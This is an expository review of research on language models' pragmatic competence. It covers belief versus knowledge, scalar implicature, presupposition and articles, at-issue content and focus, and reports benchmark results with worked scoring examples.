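Their expanded 2025 study tested 24 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, on 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%.

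The small drop for Mary suggests that the newer models treat "believe" as not requiring truth. The question "Do I believe that X?" causes more of the errors. People rarely ask others what they themselves believe, and a helpful listener may take the question to mean "Am I right about X?"

A retest by Nguyen and Salim (2026), *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, supports this explanation. They gave ten open models the same 1,000 claims, replacing "believe" with 18 other expressions. On average, accuracy with "believe" was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "vaguely remember" the gap was 50 points, while with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. In a sample of their written reasoning, the models fact-checked the claim in 43% of answers. When the claim was false, they were right in 25% of those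 answers and 76% of the others.

Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction reminding the models to answer the question about the user's belief and not to check facts. Average accuracy on false claims across "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48% to 81%. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37%. The improvement with the reminder shows that most of the models' errors were not failures to understand "believe", but it does not show that they would interpret the question correctly by themselves, since the reminder comes close to explaining what the question means.

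They also tried to reduce fact-checking by intervening inside the models, lowering their attention to the words of X while they wrote the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, and the model still judged whether X was true almost as well as before. The other nine models improved by at most one point or got slightly worse.

The size of the problem depended on the model family. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B acknowledged 97% and 93% of false beliefs, but the newer Qwen 3.5 35B acknowledged only 33%. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models, so we cannot tell from their results how the best models of late 2026 would do.

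The same kind of question works less well for "know". If X is false, "I know that X" presupposes something false, and neither "yes" nor "no" is a clearly correct reply to "Do I know that X?" Yet false claims are the ones that would show whether a model treats "know" as factive.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They told models falsehoods in 19 styles and then asked about the fact, using only facts the model had answered correctly beforehand. Across 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least likely to make a model accept the falsehood, and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most likely. One would expect this difference if models take what follows a factive verb as given, since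 "remember" is factive and "believe" is not. But the sentences with "remember" are also orders from the user, which models learn to obey, while those with "believe" only report a brother's opinion. Testing "My brother remembers that London is the capital of France" would separate the effect of the verb from that of the command.

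## What follows from the word a speaker did not choose

Listeners can draw conclusions from a word that the speaker could have used but didn't. "Theo smoked some of the cigarettes" suggests that he didn't smoke them all. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, in which the listener hears a weaker word, here "some", and infers that a stronger one, "all", doesn't apply. Articles can produce a similar inference. "Theo broke a vase in the hall" suggests that the hall had more than one vase, because otherwise the speaker would have said "the vase".

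### How the two inferences work

Jeretič and colleagues follow the usual explanation of "some", which is that cooperative speakers make the most informative true statement they can. "Theo smoked all of the cigarettes" would have been more informative, so a speaker who says "some" presumably doesn't believe it.

Articles need a different rule, which Irene Heim proposed in 1991 and linguists call Maximize Presupposition. In the version given in *A Problem for Local Maximize Presupposition!* (Anvari and Blumberg, 2019), if two competing sentences are equivalent in the context, the speaker must use the one with the stronger presupposition, provided the context satisfies it. Once we know that John has two students, "John invited both of his students" is fine and "John invited all of his students" is odd, because "both" presupposes that there are exactly two.

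The context rule from earlier shows why informativeness is not enough to explain the choice between "the" and "a". Suppose everyone knows that the hall had exactly one vase, and the only open question is whether Theo broke it. Then c = {one vase and broken, one vase and intact}. Updating c with "Theo broke the vase" or with "Theo broke a vase" leaves the same single world, so the two sentences are equally informative. They differ only in that "the" presupposes that there is exactly one vase. If the number of vases is open, the update with "the vase" is undefined and the speaker has to use "a".

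The two derivations run in parallel:

| Step | "Theo smoked some of the cigarettes" | "Theo broke a vase in the hall" |
|---|---|---|
| Unused alternative | "all of the cigarettes" | "the vase in the hall" |
| Rule | Say the most informative thing you believe. | Use the form that presupposes most, if the context allows it. |
| First conclusion | The speaker doesn't believe that he smoked them all. | The speaker isn't taking for granted that there was exactly one vase. |
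| Extra assumption | The speaker knows how many he smoked. | The speaker knows how many vases there were, and the listener would have accepted "the". |
| Final conclusion | He didn't smoke them all. | There was more than one vase. |
| Cancelled by | "In fact, he smoked them all." | "In fact, it was the only one there." |

A speaker can also cancel just the last step. "Theo smoked some of the cigarettes, maybe all of them" withdraws the assumption that the speaker knows how many he smoked, but the first conclusion still stands. With articles, cancelling works only if the number of vases wasn't already known. If everyone knows there was only one vase, "a vase" is the wrong choice, and adding "in fact, the only one" doesn't make it acceptable.

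Maximize Presupposition began as a rule about whole utterances, but Anvari and Blumberg describe evidence that it also applies to parts of them. In a sentence beginning "If John has exactly two students, then ...", people strongly prefer "both" to "all". The "if" clause filters out the presupposition of "both", so the complete sentence presupposes the same thing with either word. A rule that compared only complete sentences would therefore predict no preference.

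### "Some" and "all" in IMPPRES

The implicature half of IMPPRES from 2020 covers six kinds of scale: "some" and "all", "or" and "and", "can" and "have to", numbers such as 2 and 3, adjectives such as "good" and "excellent", and verbs such as "run" and "sprint". Each has 100 groups of 12 pairs. Half of the pairs are controls in which the two sentences plainly contradict each other, such as one with "all" and one with "none". The other half have two defensible labels, depending on whether the reader draws the implicature:

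| Premise | Hypothesis | Literal label | Label with implicature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | neutral | entailment |
| Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | Jo ate some of the cake. | neutral | entailment |
| Jo ate some of the cake. | Jo ate all of the cake. | neutral | contradiction |
| Jo ate all of the cake. | Jo ate some of the cake. | entailment | contradiction |
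| Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | Jo ate none of the cake. | neutral | contradiction |
| Jo ate none of the cake. | Jo didn't eat all of the cake. | entailment | contradiction |

BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, passed the controls for all six scales. On the other pairs with "some" and "all", 55% of its answers matched the implicature, 36% matched the literal meaning and 9% matched neither. It drew the implicature more often when "some" was in the premise. This makes sense because the premise is what somebody said, and the hypothesis is only a claim to check against it.

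For "or" and "and", the adjectives, and the verbs, BERT labelled the pairs "entailment" in both directions, as if "good" meant "excellent". Its answers on modals and numbers followed no clear pattern. These failures show gaps in BERT's grasp of word meanings. They can't be used to judge its pragmatics, because a model has to distinguish the stronger word from the weaker one before it can infer why a speaker avoided the stronger one.

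Even the result for "some" has a simpler explanation. BERT drew the implicature more often when the hypothesis contained "all" than when it contained "not all". It would show this pattern if it had merely learned that sentences with "some" and sentences with "all" tend to conflict, though Jeretič and colleagues suggest that seeing both words of the scale may have made the reasoning easier. BERT probably didn't learn such a conflict from many explicit examples in MultiNLI, because in the sample that experts checked for presuppositions, at least two of them agreed on only three implicatures, none from a scale like this one.

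### Four boxes and the word "or"

"Or" supports several inferences, and linguists disagree about whether they all come from reasoning about alternatives. Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines*, compared three of them with an ordinary scalar implicature:

| Inference | Sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| ignorance | This box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball. | The speaker isn't certain of either colour and considers both possible. |
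| distributive | Every box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball. | Some box contains a blue ball and some box contains a yellow one. |
| free choice | This box might contain a blue ball or a yellow ball. | It might contain a blue ball, and it might contain a yellow one. |
| scalar implicature | It is possible that this box contains a blue ball. | There might also be no blue ball in it. |

The traditional account derives the ignorance inference in two steps. First, the speaker could have said "This box contains a blue ball", which is stronger than the sentence with "or", but didn't, so the speaker is presumably not certain that there is a blue ball. The same reasoning applies to yellow. Second, if the speaker had ruled out blue, they would be certain of yellow, because they believe that the box contains one or the other. That would contradict the first step, so the speaker must consider both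 colours possible. On this account, people should infer that both colours are possible only after inferring that the speaker is uncertain.

Earlier experiments on people tested this with three open boxes and a closed "mystery box" that always has the same contents as one of the open ones. Suppose one open box contains a yellow ball and a blue ball, and the other two contain only a yellow ball. A character says "The mystery box contains a blue ball or a yellow ball". The character should be certain that it contains a yellow ball, and a blue ball is possible. If all three open boxes contain only yellow balls, a blue ball is impossible. People called the sentence "good" more often in the first case than in the second, so they seem to care whether both colours are possible even when the speaker is certain about yellow. This is evidence against the two-step derivation.

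Tsvilodub and colleagues turned the pictures into text and checked whether each of 16 models gave "good" or "bad" the higher probability as an answer. They then analysed the five models that did best on control sentences. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 70B and two versions of Mixtral showed the same contrast between the two arrangements of boxes as humans did, while the instruction-tuned Mistral accepted the sentence in both.

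GPT-3.5 explained 68% of the variation in people's answers across all the experiments, and Llama explained 66%. These figures are inflated by the controls, because a model gets part of its score just for accepting obviously true sentences and rejecting obviously false ones. On free choice, Llama rejected the target sentences as people did, but its fit to the human data was zero, as one would expect if it had also rejected the true control sentences.

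The models' scores on the controls also cast doubt on the overall comparison. The human studies excluded anyone who scored below 70% on the controls in one study or below 80% in the other two. GPT-3.5 scored 94% in the first study but 72% and 76% in the others, and Llama missed the cutoff in the first study by one point. None of the five models would have met the cutoff in all three studies. Tsvilodub and colleagues recommend caution in using such results to decide between linguistic theories.

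### Informative answers and literal readings

Newer tests mostly cover other kinds of implied meaning. One of them directly tests the expectation behind "some", that speakers will be as informative as necessary. In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) gave small models questions with two possible answers, one of which breaks a rule of conversation. For example, "How do you prefer your tea?" came with the helpful answer "With milk" and the unhelpful answer "In a cup". The models were trained on fewer than 100 million words or word pieces to make them more comparable to children.

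On average, the models trained on the most text gave the more informative answer a higher probability 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They preferred true answers to absurd ones, such as "I live on the moon", 74% of the time. OLMo-1B, which was trained on about 3 trillion word pieces, reached 76% on informativeness. Eight children aged about six or seven scored 58% on a much shorter version of the test. So even a fairly small model can learn to prefer informative answers if it is trained on enough text, but this does not show that it can work out what an uninformative answer implies.

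In *VakyArth*, the 2026 benchmark in four Indian languages, many of the multiple-choice questions include a wrong option based on a literal reading. In one question, a teacher tells Rahul in Hindi that he has conquered a fort by passing his exam, which is a common way of praising someone. Read literally, it would mean that Rahul had won a real fort. Three of the four options are wrong, so a model choosing at random among those three would pick the literal one 33.3% of the time. Five models with 8 to 111 billion parameters picked it in 59.1% of their wrong answers.

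The figure covers every multiple-choice question with a clear literal option, not just those about implicature. It shows that the errors were not random, but it provides little evidence about how models handle alternatives, because knowing what "conquered a fort" means is more like knowing a word than like working out why somebody said "some". Random choice is also a weak baseline, since the test's creators wrote these options to be tempting, and a person who didn't know the Hindi expression might well choose the same one.

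The models were also more literal in the NLI version. When the correct label was "contradiction", they answered "entailment" 53.8% of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1% of the time. This fits a preference for literal readings, but a general tendency to answer "entailment" would produce the same result. Results on implicature varied widely by model and language. Gemma 4 31B answered 100% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in Malayalam and 60% in Punjabi, while Llama 3 8B answered 10% correctly in Punjabi. There were only about ten questions per language.

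### What "the" requires

To reason about "good" and "excellent", BERT needed information about which was stronger. Likewise, to infer anything from the absence of "the", a model needs information about when "the" would have been appropriate. One requirement for using "the" is that the thing it refers to exists. "John owns a dog" introduces a dog that later sentences can refer to, but "John doesn't own a dog" normally does not, so continuing with "It has a red collar" is strange.

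Schuster and Linzen (2022), in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 notice the difference. Simply comparing the probability of "It has a red collar" after the two sentences could mislead, because one of them may have a single very likely continuation that leaves little probability for anything else. They therefore compared it with a continuation that suits both contexts, "It is not a big deal". If R is the sentence about the collar, N the neutral one and C the context, the measure is

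P(R | C) / [P(R | C) + P(N | C)]

In an invented example, R and N have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 after "John owns a dog", and 0.003 and 0.006 after "John doesn't own a dog". The raw probability of R is higher in the wrong context, but its share of the two words' combined probability is 67% in the right context and 33% in the wrong one.

By this measure, the models preferred the right context for almost every item with negation, and also for those contrasting "managed to" with "failed to". They were at chance on items contrasting "know" with "doubt", but people were inconsistent on these too. After "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat", many people chose "It is very noisy at night", apparently because they took the noise as a reason for the doubt.

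The models could have passed the negation items just by learning that "it" often refers to nothing after a negated sentence. So in a second experiment, each context contained two nouns, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", and the models had to prefer "The dog follows him wherever he goes" to the same sentence about the cat. Schuster and Linzen also swapped the nouns and the order of the clauses, which gave four versions of each item. People were almost perfect. Every model did worse, and scores were much lower when a model had to get all four versions of an item right. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four versions more than half of the time, so its preference on those items didn't depend on the context. GPT-3 did this only 7% of the time.

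The models made the same mistake when they wrote freely. GPT-3 continued "Chris managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag" with "The bag is not stuffed". A linguistics student examined expressions in GPT-3's continuations and found that 21.1% of them referred to something that, like the bag, the original sentence had mentioned but not introduced as existing.

#### One dog or two?

"The dog" also requires that there be only one relevant dog. Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, separated four properties: existence, uniqueness (a singular "the" needs exactly one candidate), plurality ("the dogs" needs more than one) and novelty ("a dog" introduces a new dog). Their contexts mention zero, one or two dogs:

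| Context | "The dog is very cute." | "The dogs are very cute." |
|---|---|---|
| John owns a dog but Mark doesn't own a dog. | fine | odd |
| John doesn't own a dog but Mark owns a dog. | fine | odd |
| John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too. | odd | fine |
| John doesn't own a dog and Mark doesn't own a dog either. | odd | odd |

Zhu and Frank tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and two older OpenAI models by comparing the probabilities of the continuations. All seven almost always gave "The dog is very cute" a higher probability after a context with one dog than after one with none. Every model did worse on comparisons between one dog and two. In one of these, the larger Llama 2 models did worse than the smaller ones.

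The models might not have learned that "the dog" requires a single dog, or they might have learned this but failed to treat John's dog and Mark's dog as different animals. Zhu and Frank favour the second explanation, because the models did better when the text stated that the dogs were distinct. A third possible explanation is that a context mentioning two dogs makes any sentence about a dog more likely. Zhu and Frank used raw probabilities, with no neutral continuation to correct for this. But there is no obvious reason why stating that the dogs are different would remove that effect, so it probably isn't the full explanation.

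If Zhu and Frank are right, the models' weak point is the inference that Maximize Presupposition explains. When a speaker says "Mark owns a dog too", we infer that this is a second dog because the speaker would otherwise have said that Mark owns "the dog" or "it" too. General knowledge also helps, since two men seldom own the same dog.

*Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) extends this kind of test to sentences with words such as "every", "if" and "or".

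### Choosing between "a" and "the"

The most direct test of Maximize Presupposition uses short German stories about fruit, which psychologists first used with people. In an English version, a bowl might hold an apple and two pears, and the model would fill the gap in "Lisa ate ___ apple" or "Lisa ate ___ pear". "The" is right for the apple and "a" for the pear. In other items, the choice is between "both" and "all". People reliably choose the words that the principle predicts.

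Judith Sieker and Sina Zarrieß gave these items to BERT and related models in 2023 and found that they strongly favoured "a" everywhere. One possible reason is that the story itself introduces the fruit with "a", so the models may simply have repeated it. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, repeated the test with 14 newer models, naming the two candidate words in the prompt. Some of the results were:

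| Model | Correct word chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 42 |

Most models still did much better when the story required "a" than when it required "the", where many scored at or below chance. Some of the low scores also reflect a failure to follow instructions. About a third of Qwen 3 14B's answers were not in the requested format, and these apparently counted as wrong. Many of the weaker models did better when they only had to judge a finished sentence.

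The perfect scores of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, show that the old preference for "a" is not a permanent limitation of language models. But they don't show that these models compare presuppositions, because the rule "use 'the' if the story mentions one of these and 'a' if it mentions several" would give the same answers. A model could learn that rule from ordinary text without comparing the sentence with others the speaker might have said.

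### Reasoning about alternatives or learned associations?

The same doubt applies to "some", because people write "some but not all" so often that a model could learn to connect "some" with "not all" directly. Schuster and Linzen's second experiment rules out one such shortcut, but a model could still pass it by avoiding whichever noun comes soon after "doesn't".

Varying what the speaker knows can show whether a model takes that knowledge into account or relies on a fixed link between "some" and "not all". If Ann has marked all ten exams and says "Some of my students passed", we infer that some failed. If she has marked only three, we shouldn't infer this, because she doesn't know how the other seven students did. A model that relied on the fixed link would make the inference in both cases.

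A stricter test would change which words the speaker has available. This is difficult with real words, because "some" and "all" appear together so often in a model's training data. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a study of what models infer from connecting words, uses invented nouns such as "wug" and "dax" for things that are not in the training data. The nouns come in pairs, so that a model can't answer just by picking the only new word in the text.

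The same idea would work for alternatives. Suppose there are three lamps, and a speaker who can see them all has only two signals. "Wug" means that at least one lamp is on, and "dax" means that all three are. The speaker says "wug". In a second version of the game, "dax" does not exist. The quantity of interest is

E = P(not all | "wug", with "dax" available) − P(not all | "wug", without "dax")

The Rational Speech Act equations give a rough estimate of E if one, two or three lit lamps are equally likely, neither signal has a cost, and α is 1. The literal meaning of "wug" leaves a probability of 2/3 that not all the lamps are on. When all three are on, a literal listener would assign that situation a probability of 1 after "dax" and 1/3 after "wug", so the speaker chooses "wug" only 1/3 ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 1/4 of the time. When one or two are on, the speaker always says "wug". The probability that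 not all are on is therefore 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%, after "wug". It stays at 67% if "dax" is not available, so E is about 22 percentage points. A model that uses only the literal meaning of "wug" would have an E of zero.

A third version should instead remove an irrelevant signal, such as one for the colour of the lamps, to check whether models react to any change in the list. The test for articles could use two invented articles, one of which speakers may use only when there is exactly one thing of the kind.

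A model that passed would show that it can reason about alternatives when the task spells them out. It might still rely on a memorised link between "some" and "not all" when it reads "some" in an ordinary sentence, and people may do the same with such a common word.

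## Background remarks and stress: what a sentence is mainly about

Someone who says "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous" makes two claims. The main point, or at-issue content, is that the librarian is famous, and the remark about pasta is an aside. Word order and commas distinguish the two here, but in speech, stress often has a similar function. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" contain the same words, but one can be true while the other is false.

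### Objecting to an aside

A listener who answers "No, that's not true" seems to deny that the librarian is famous. To object to the aside, the listener would more naturally say "Hey, wait a minute, she hates pasta!" Tonhauser explains in *Diagnosing (not-)at-issue content* that the main point answers the speakers' current question, and that a plain "no" rejects that answer. To challenge anything else, the listener has to interrupt the conversation.

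The same holds for presuppositions. "Juan lives in Maria's house" presupposes that Maria has a house, but someone who replies "No, that's not true" can only be denying that Juan lives there. The sentence is also a good answer to "Where does Juan live?" and a bad one to "What does Maria have?", although it gives information about both.

People follow this pattern less strictly than the examples suggest. Syrett and Koev (2014), in *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status*, asked 42 students to choose between "That's not true" and "Hey, wait a minute" to begin an objection. The students chose "Hey, wait a minute" 77% of the time when objecting to an aside, but still chose it 54.4% of the time when objecting to the main clause, perhaps because it is a polite way to disagree.

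In a second experiment, every reply began with "No", and 38 students chose which part of the sentence it denied. They chose the main clause 73.9% of the time. They rejected a "who" clause more often when it came at the end of the sentence, as in "The symphony hired my friend Sophie, who is a classical violinist". In that position, they rejected it about a third of the time.

Participants judged a sentence false when its main clause was true but its aside was false, so an aside still counts towards the truth of the sentence. At-issue content is what the speaker is mainly saying, but it is not the only content that has to be true.

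### A first test with fixed replies

Kim, Yu and Ettinger (2022), in *No, they did not*, adapted the "No" test for six small models, including BERT and RoBERTa. They built 300 short dialogues from templates. In one, Marco says "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog", and Ellie replies "No, he ___ not". If the missing word is "did", Ellie is denying that the nurse adopted a dog, and if it is "does", she is denying that the nurse has an interest in French cuisine.

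All six models gave the higher probability to the word that targets the main clause more often than chance. BERT and RoBERTa did so almost every time, a stronger preference than people showed. Changing "No" to "Wait no" weakened the preference only slightly.

The main clause also ends closer to the reply, so the models might have responded to whatever came last. To check this, Kim and colleagues joined the two claims with "and", which made both part of the main point, as in "The nurse has interest in French cuisine and adopted a rescue dog". Most models then chose the later claim only about half the time. BERT and RoBERTa still leaned towards it, but much less than before.

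The choice of words caused a more serious problem. Three of the models were "distilled" (smaller copies trained to imitate a larger model), and these tended to choose "did" or "does" regardless of which clause the word matched, probably because these words are common in such replies. Only two of the six auxiliary verbs in the test could fit any one dialogue, yet even the best models ranked those two highest in only 20% to 30% of cases. It was therefore hard to tell whether a model was favoring the main clause or simply choosing a frequent word.

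### Letting the model write the replies

Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, reused the 300 sentences but let each model write its own replies. Their method has four steps:

1. **Divide** the sentence into two: "The librarian likes pasta" and "The librarian is famous".
2. **Generate** replies to each short sentence with the model.
3. **Recombine** the two into the original sentence, "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous".
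4. **Compare** how probable the model finds each reply after the full sentence.

Let U be the full sentence, m₁ to mₙ the replies written for the main clause, and a₁ to aₙ those written for the aside. The score of a reply r is its log probability divided by its length in word pieces, |r|, so that long replies are not at a disadvantage:

s(r | U) = log P(r | U) / |r|

The model's preference for the main clause is the share of pairs in which the reply to the main clause has the higher score:

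preference = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(mᵢ | U) > s(aⱼ | U)]

The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Here is an example with two replies for each part and invented probabilities:

| Reply | Written for | log P | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What is she famous for?" | main clause | −7.2 | 6 | −1.2 |
| "I had no idea!" | main clause | −10.0 | 5 | −2.0 |
| "Does she cook it herself?" | aside | −9.6 | 6 | −1.6 |
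| "So do I!" | aside | −9.6 | 4 | −2.4 |

"What is she famous for?" beats both replies to the aside, while "I had no idea!" beats only "So do I!" The preference is therefore three of the four pairs, or 75%. A model that didn't distinguish the two parts would score about 50%. Kim and Misra used ten replies for each part, which gives 100 comparisons per sentence.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. "I had no idea!" would be just as good a reply to the news about pasta, but it counts as a reply to the main clause because the model wrote it for that part. Kim and Misra kept the most probable replies, which are likely to include many general ones like this. These add noise and probably make the measured preference smaller than the real one.

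#### Results

Kim and Misra tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, for a total of ten models. As in the 2022 study, they compared each sentence with a version that joined the two claims with "and". The models preferred the second claim more strongly when the first was an aside than when "and" linked the two, so recency alone cannot explain the preference. The published coefficients suggest a difference of about 14 percentage points. Neither swapping the claims, as in "The librarian, who is famous, likes pasta", nor model size made a significant difference.

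The difference was larger in the instruction-tuned models, by about 11 points. Kim and Misra suggest that instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to pragmatics, even without training on this task. But the tuned models got a chat message asking for a natural, brief reply, while the base models got a dialogue written as in a novel, so some of the gain may come from the prompt format.

More training of this kind doesn't always bring models closer to people, either. In *Discourse Sensitivity in Attraction Effects*, Kim and Davis (2025) tested how a phrase's role in a conversation affects verb agreement mistakes. Of their 25 models, those that behaved most like people were mostly small ones trained on dialogue.

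In a second experiment, Kim and Misra began the replies with either "No, that's not true!" or "Hey, wait a minute!" "Hey, wait a minute!" reduced the preference for the main clause in sentences with an aside, but not in those with "and". This is the right pattern, since only the sentences with an aside contain a background remark to object to. The models still favoured the main clause overall, and instruction tuning brought no clear benefit this time.

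Kim and Misra contrast this partial effect with people, for whom they say the phrase shifts the target to the aside. The human data do not quite show that, because Syrett and Koev told participants what the objection was about and let them choose the phrase, while the models got the phrase and had to choose the target. By Syrett and Koev's figures, if people objected to both parts equally often, "Hey, wait a minute" would introduce an objection to the aside 77 / (77 + 54.4) = 59% of the time. If they objected to the main clause 60% of the time, the phrase would go with each part about equally often. So a model that still leans towards the main clause may be closer to people than it seems.

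#### Main point or main clause?

In all of these sentences, the main point is also the grammatical main clause. A model could get the right result by learning that replies usually concern the main verb, without tracking what the conversation is about. Asides at the end of a sentence would help separate the two, because people reject them more readily, but Kim and Misra did not test any.

A stronger test would keep the sentence and change the question before it. Suppose someone says "Theo says that Ana is in Rome". If the question was "Where is Ana?", the reply "No, she's in Paris" is natural. If it was "What did Theo say?", "No, he said Paris" fits better. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a model that changed its replies accordingly would have to be using the question.

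### How stress changes what a sentence says

Linguists use the term "focus" for the part of a sentence that a speaker marks as important, and they write it in capitals. Suppose Mary gave away just two things, a book to her teacher and a book to her friend. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false.

On the usual account, developed by the linguist Mats Rooth, focus determines a set of alternatives, which we get by replacing the stressed word with others of the same kind:

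| Stressed word | Alternatives | Is another alternative true? |
|---|---|---|
| BOOK | Mary gave her teacher a pen, a cake, a scarf ... | no |
| TEACHER | Mary gave her friend, her brother, her neighbour ... a book | yes, her friend got one |

Both versions presuppose that Mary gave her teacher a book. "Only" adds that no other alternative is true, so the second version is false because Mary also gave her friend a book.

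In answers to questions, stress affects only whether the sentence fits the question. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one, but both are true in the same situations.

Stress changes what a sentence with "too" presupposes. "The PATIENT greeted the nurse, too" presupposes that someone else greeted the nurse, whereas "The patient greeted the NURSE, too" presupposes that the patient greeted someone else. After "The doctor greeted the nurse", only the first presupposition is satisfied.

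A model can know roughly what "only" suggests without being able to use stress. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate how able the people in various sentences were. Both gave higher ratings for sentences with "only" than for those with "even". For "only", the human average was 4.31 out of 5, while Llama gave a 5 every time. But the stress did not vary, so the test cannot show whether Llama knows which alternatives "only" excludes.

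### Pasternak's test of focus

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested this with 282 minimal pairs, in which the two sentences differ only in which word is marked. Each pair comes with some context that makes one sentence better. The table shows the six kinds of item, with most of the contexts reworded. The last two columns give the word that is marked in the better and the worse sentence:

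| Kind | Pairs | Context | Sentence | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "only" | 52 | Larry's Pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else. | Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the bar. | BAR | DRINKS |
| answer to a question | 50 | Who got a book from Phil? | Phil gave a book to the senator. | SENATOR | BOOK |
| "too" | 50 | The senior engineer received a bonus, | and the junior engineer got a bonus, too. | JUNIOR | BONUS |
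| "usually", "mostly" and similar adverbs | 40 | When Dolly buys rugs, she mostly pays cash. | Dolly mostly uses cash to buy rugs. | CASH | RUGS |
| correction with "not" | 40 | Sarah thought about a green shirt but bought a red one. | Sarah didn't buy the green shirt. | GREEN | SHIRT |
| contrast after "not" | 50 | Sandy didn't unlock the door. | The door is still locked. | LOCKED | DOOR |

Text has no single way to show stress, so Pasternak used eight: capitals, underlining, and two versions each of bold, italic and emphasised text. This gave 2,256 pairs. The 17 instruction-tuned models came from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families and had between 600 million and 35 billion parameters.

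#### Three ways of asking

Pasternak compared three methods. With string probability, a model is right if it gives the better sentence a higher probability after the context. With forced choice, the prompt contains both sentences, labelled A and B, and the model has to pick the better one. With yes/no prompts, the model is given one sentence at a time and has to classify it as acceptable or not. Each kind of prompt had two wordings.

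Models often favour one label, so the forced-choice prompts presented each pair in both orders. The model is right if

log P("A" | better is A) + log P("B" | better is B) > log P("B" | better is A) + log P("A" | better is B)

This rule removes a fixed bias towards "A" or "B", but it also makes the scores higher than a user might expect. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 90% when the better sentence is A, and 70% when the better sentence is B. The left side is log(0.9 × 0.3) = log 0.27 and the right side is log(0.1 × 0.7) = log 0.07, so the item counts as correct. But the model's most likely answer is "A" in both orders, which is wrong in one of them. The scores measure whether the model favours the better sentence once the bias is removed, and its actual answers could be right less often. The rule for yes/no prompts works similarly.

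#### Results

By string probability, all 17 models did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The prompts worked badly for small models and better for large ones, and forced choice generally worked better than yes/no questions. The three highest scores all came from forced choice:

- Gemma 4 31B, second wording: 95.3%
- Gemma 4 31B, first wording: 91.7%
- Qwen3.5 27B, first wording: 91.3%

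Gemma 4 31B did better with forced choice than with string probability on all six kinds of item. Pasternak attributes this to the fact that models seldom put a word in bold or capitals without being asked. A model is therefore unlikely to write either sentence, which makes the difference between them harder to detect. In a forced-choice prompt, the marks are already there and the model only has to compare the sentences. Pasternak suggests that string probability is more like a test of production and prompting more like a test of comprehension, which is relevant to a wider dispute about the two methods.

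#### What the controls rule out

Some words attract stress in any context. Even without context, "Mary greeted the VICAR" is more natural than "Mary greeted THE vicar", so a model could pass some items without reading the context. Pasternak therefore also ran every item without its context. The larger models still scored slightly above chance, which shows some bias in the items, but they scored much higher with context.

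The control does not rule out every shortcut that uses the context. In the examples for questions, "too" and contrast after "not", the correct stress falls on a word that does not appear in the context. A model could learn to stress new words without working out any alternatives. This rule does not help with the "only" example, where "drinks" and "bar" both appear in the context. But accuracy was mostly high for "only" and lower for "too", the opposite of what we would expect if the models relied mainly on this rule.

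Another limitation of the "only" items is that the context makes the better sentence true but leaves open whether the worse one is true. Larry's Pub might serve nothing but drinks at the bar, which would make both sentences true. Pasternak also tested some of the models with contexts that made the worse sentence false, and their results were poorer. He attributes this to the more complicated contexts, which is plausible. Still, the main results do not show how well models recognise that a change of stress has made a sentence false.

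### Invented marks

In the second experiment, Pasternak marked stress with ten random strings of symbols instead of capitals and bold. Each string had three to five characters, which appeared before the stressed word and in reverse after it, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Applying all ten strings to each of the 282 pairs gave 2,820 new pairs.

Accuracy fell, but string probability still beat chance for all 17 models. Accuracy fell less with forced choice, as Pasternak had predicted from the idea that unusual text affects string probability most. This difference remained when Pasternak took into account string probability's higher starting scores. Forced choice significantly outperformed string probability in 12 combinations of model and wording, compared with 5 in the first experiment. Yes/no prompts gave results close to chance.

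The models must therefore have treated an unfamiliar string as highlighting the word inside it, and then related that word to the context. Knowledge of particular marks, such as how writers use italics after "only", would not have been enough.

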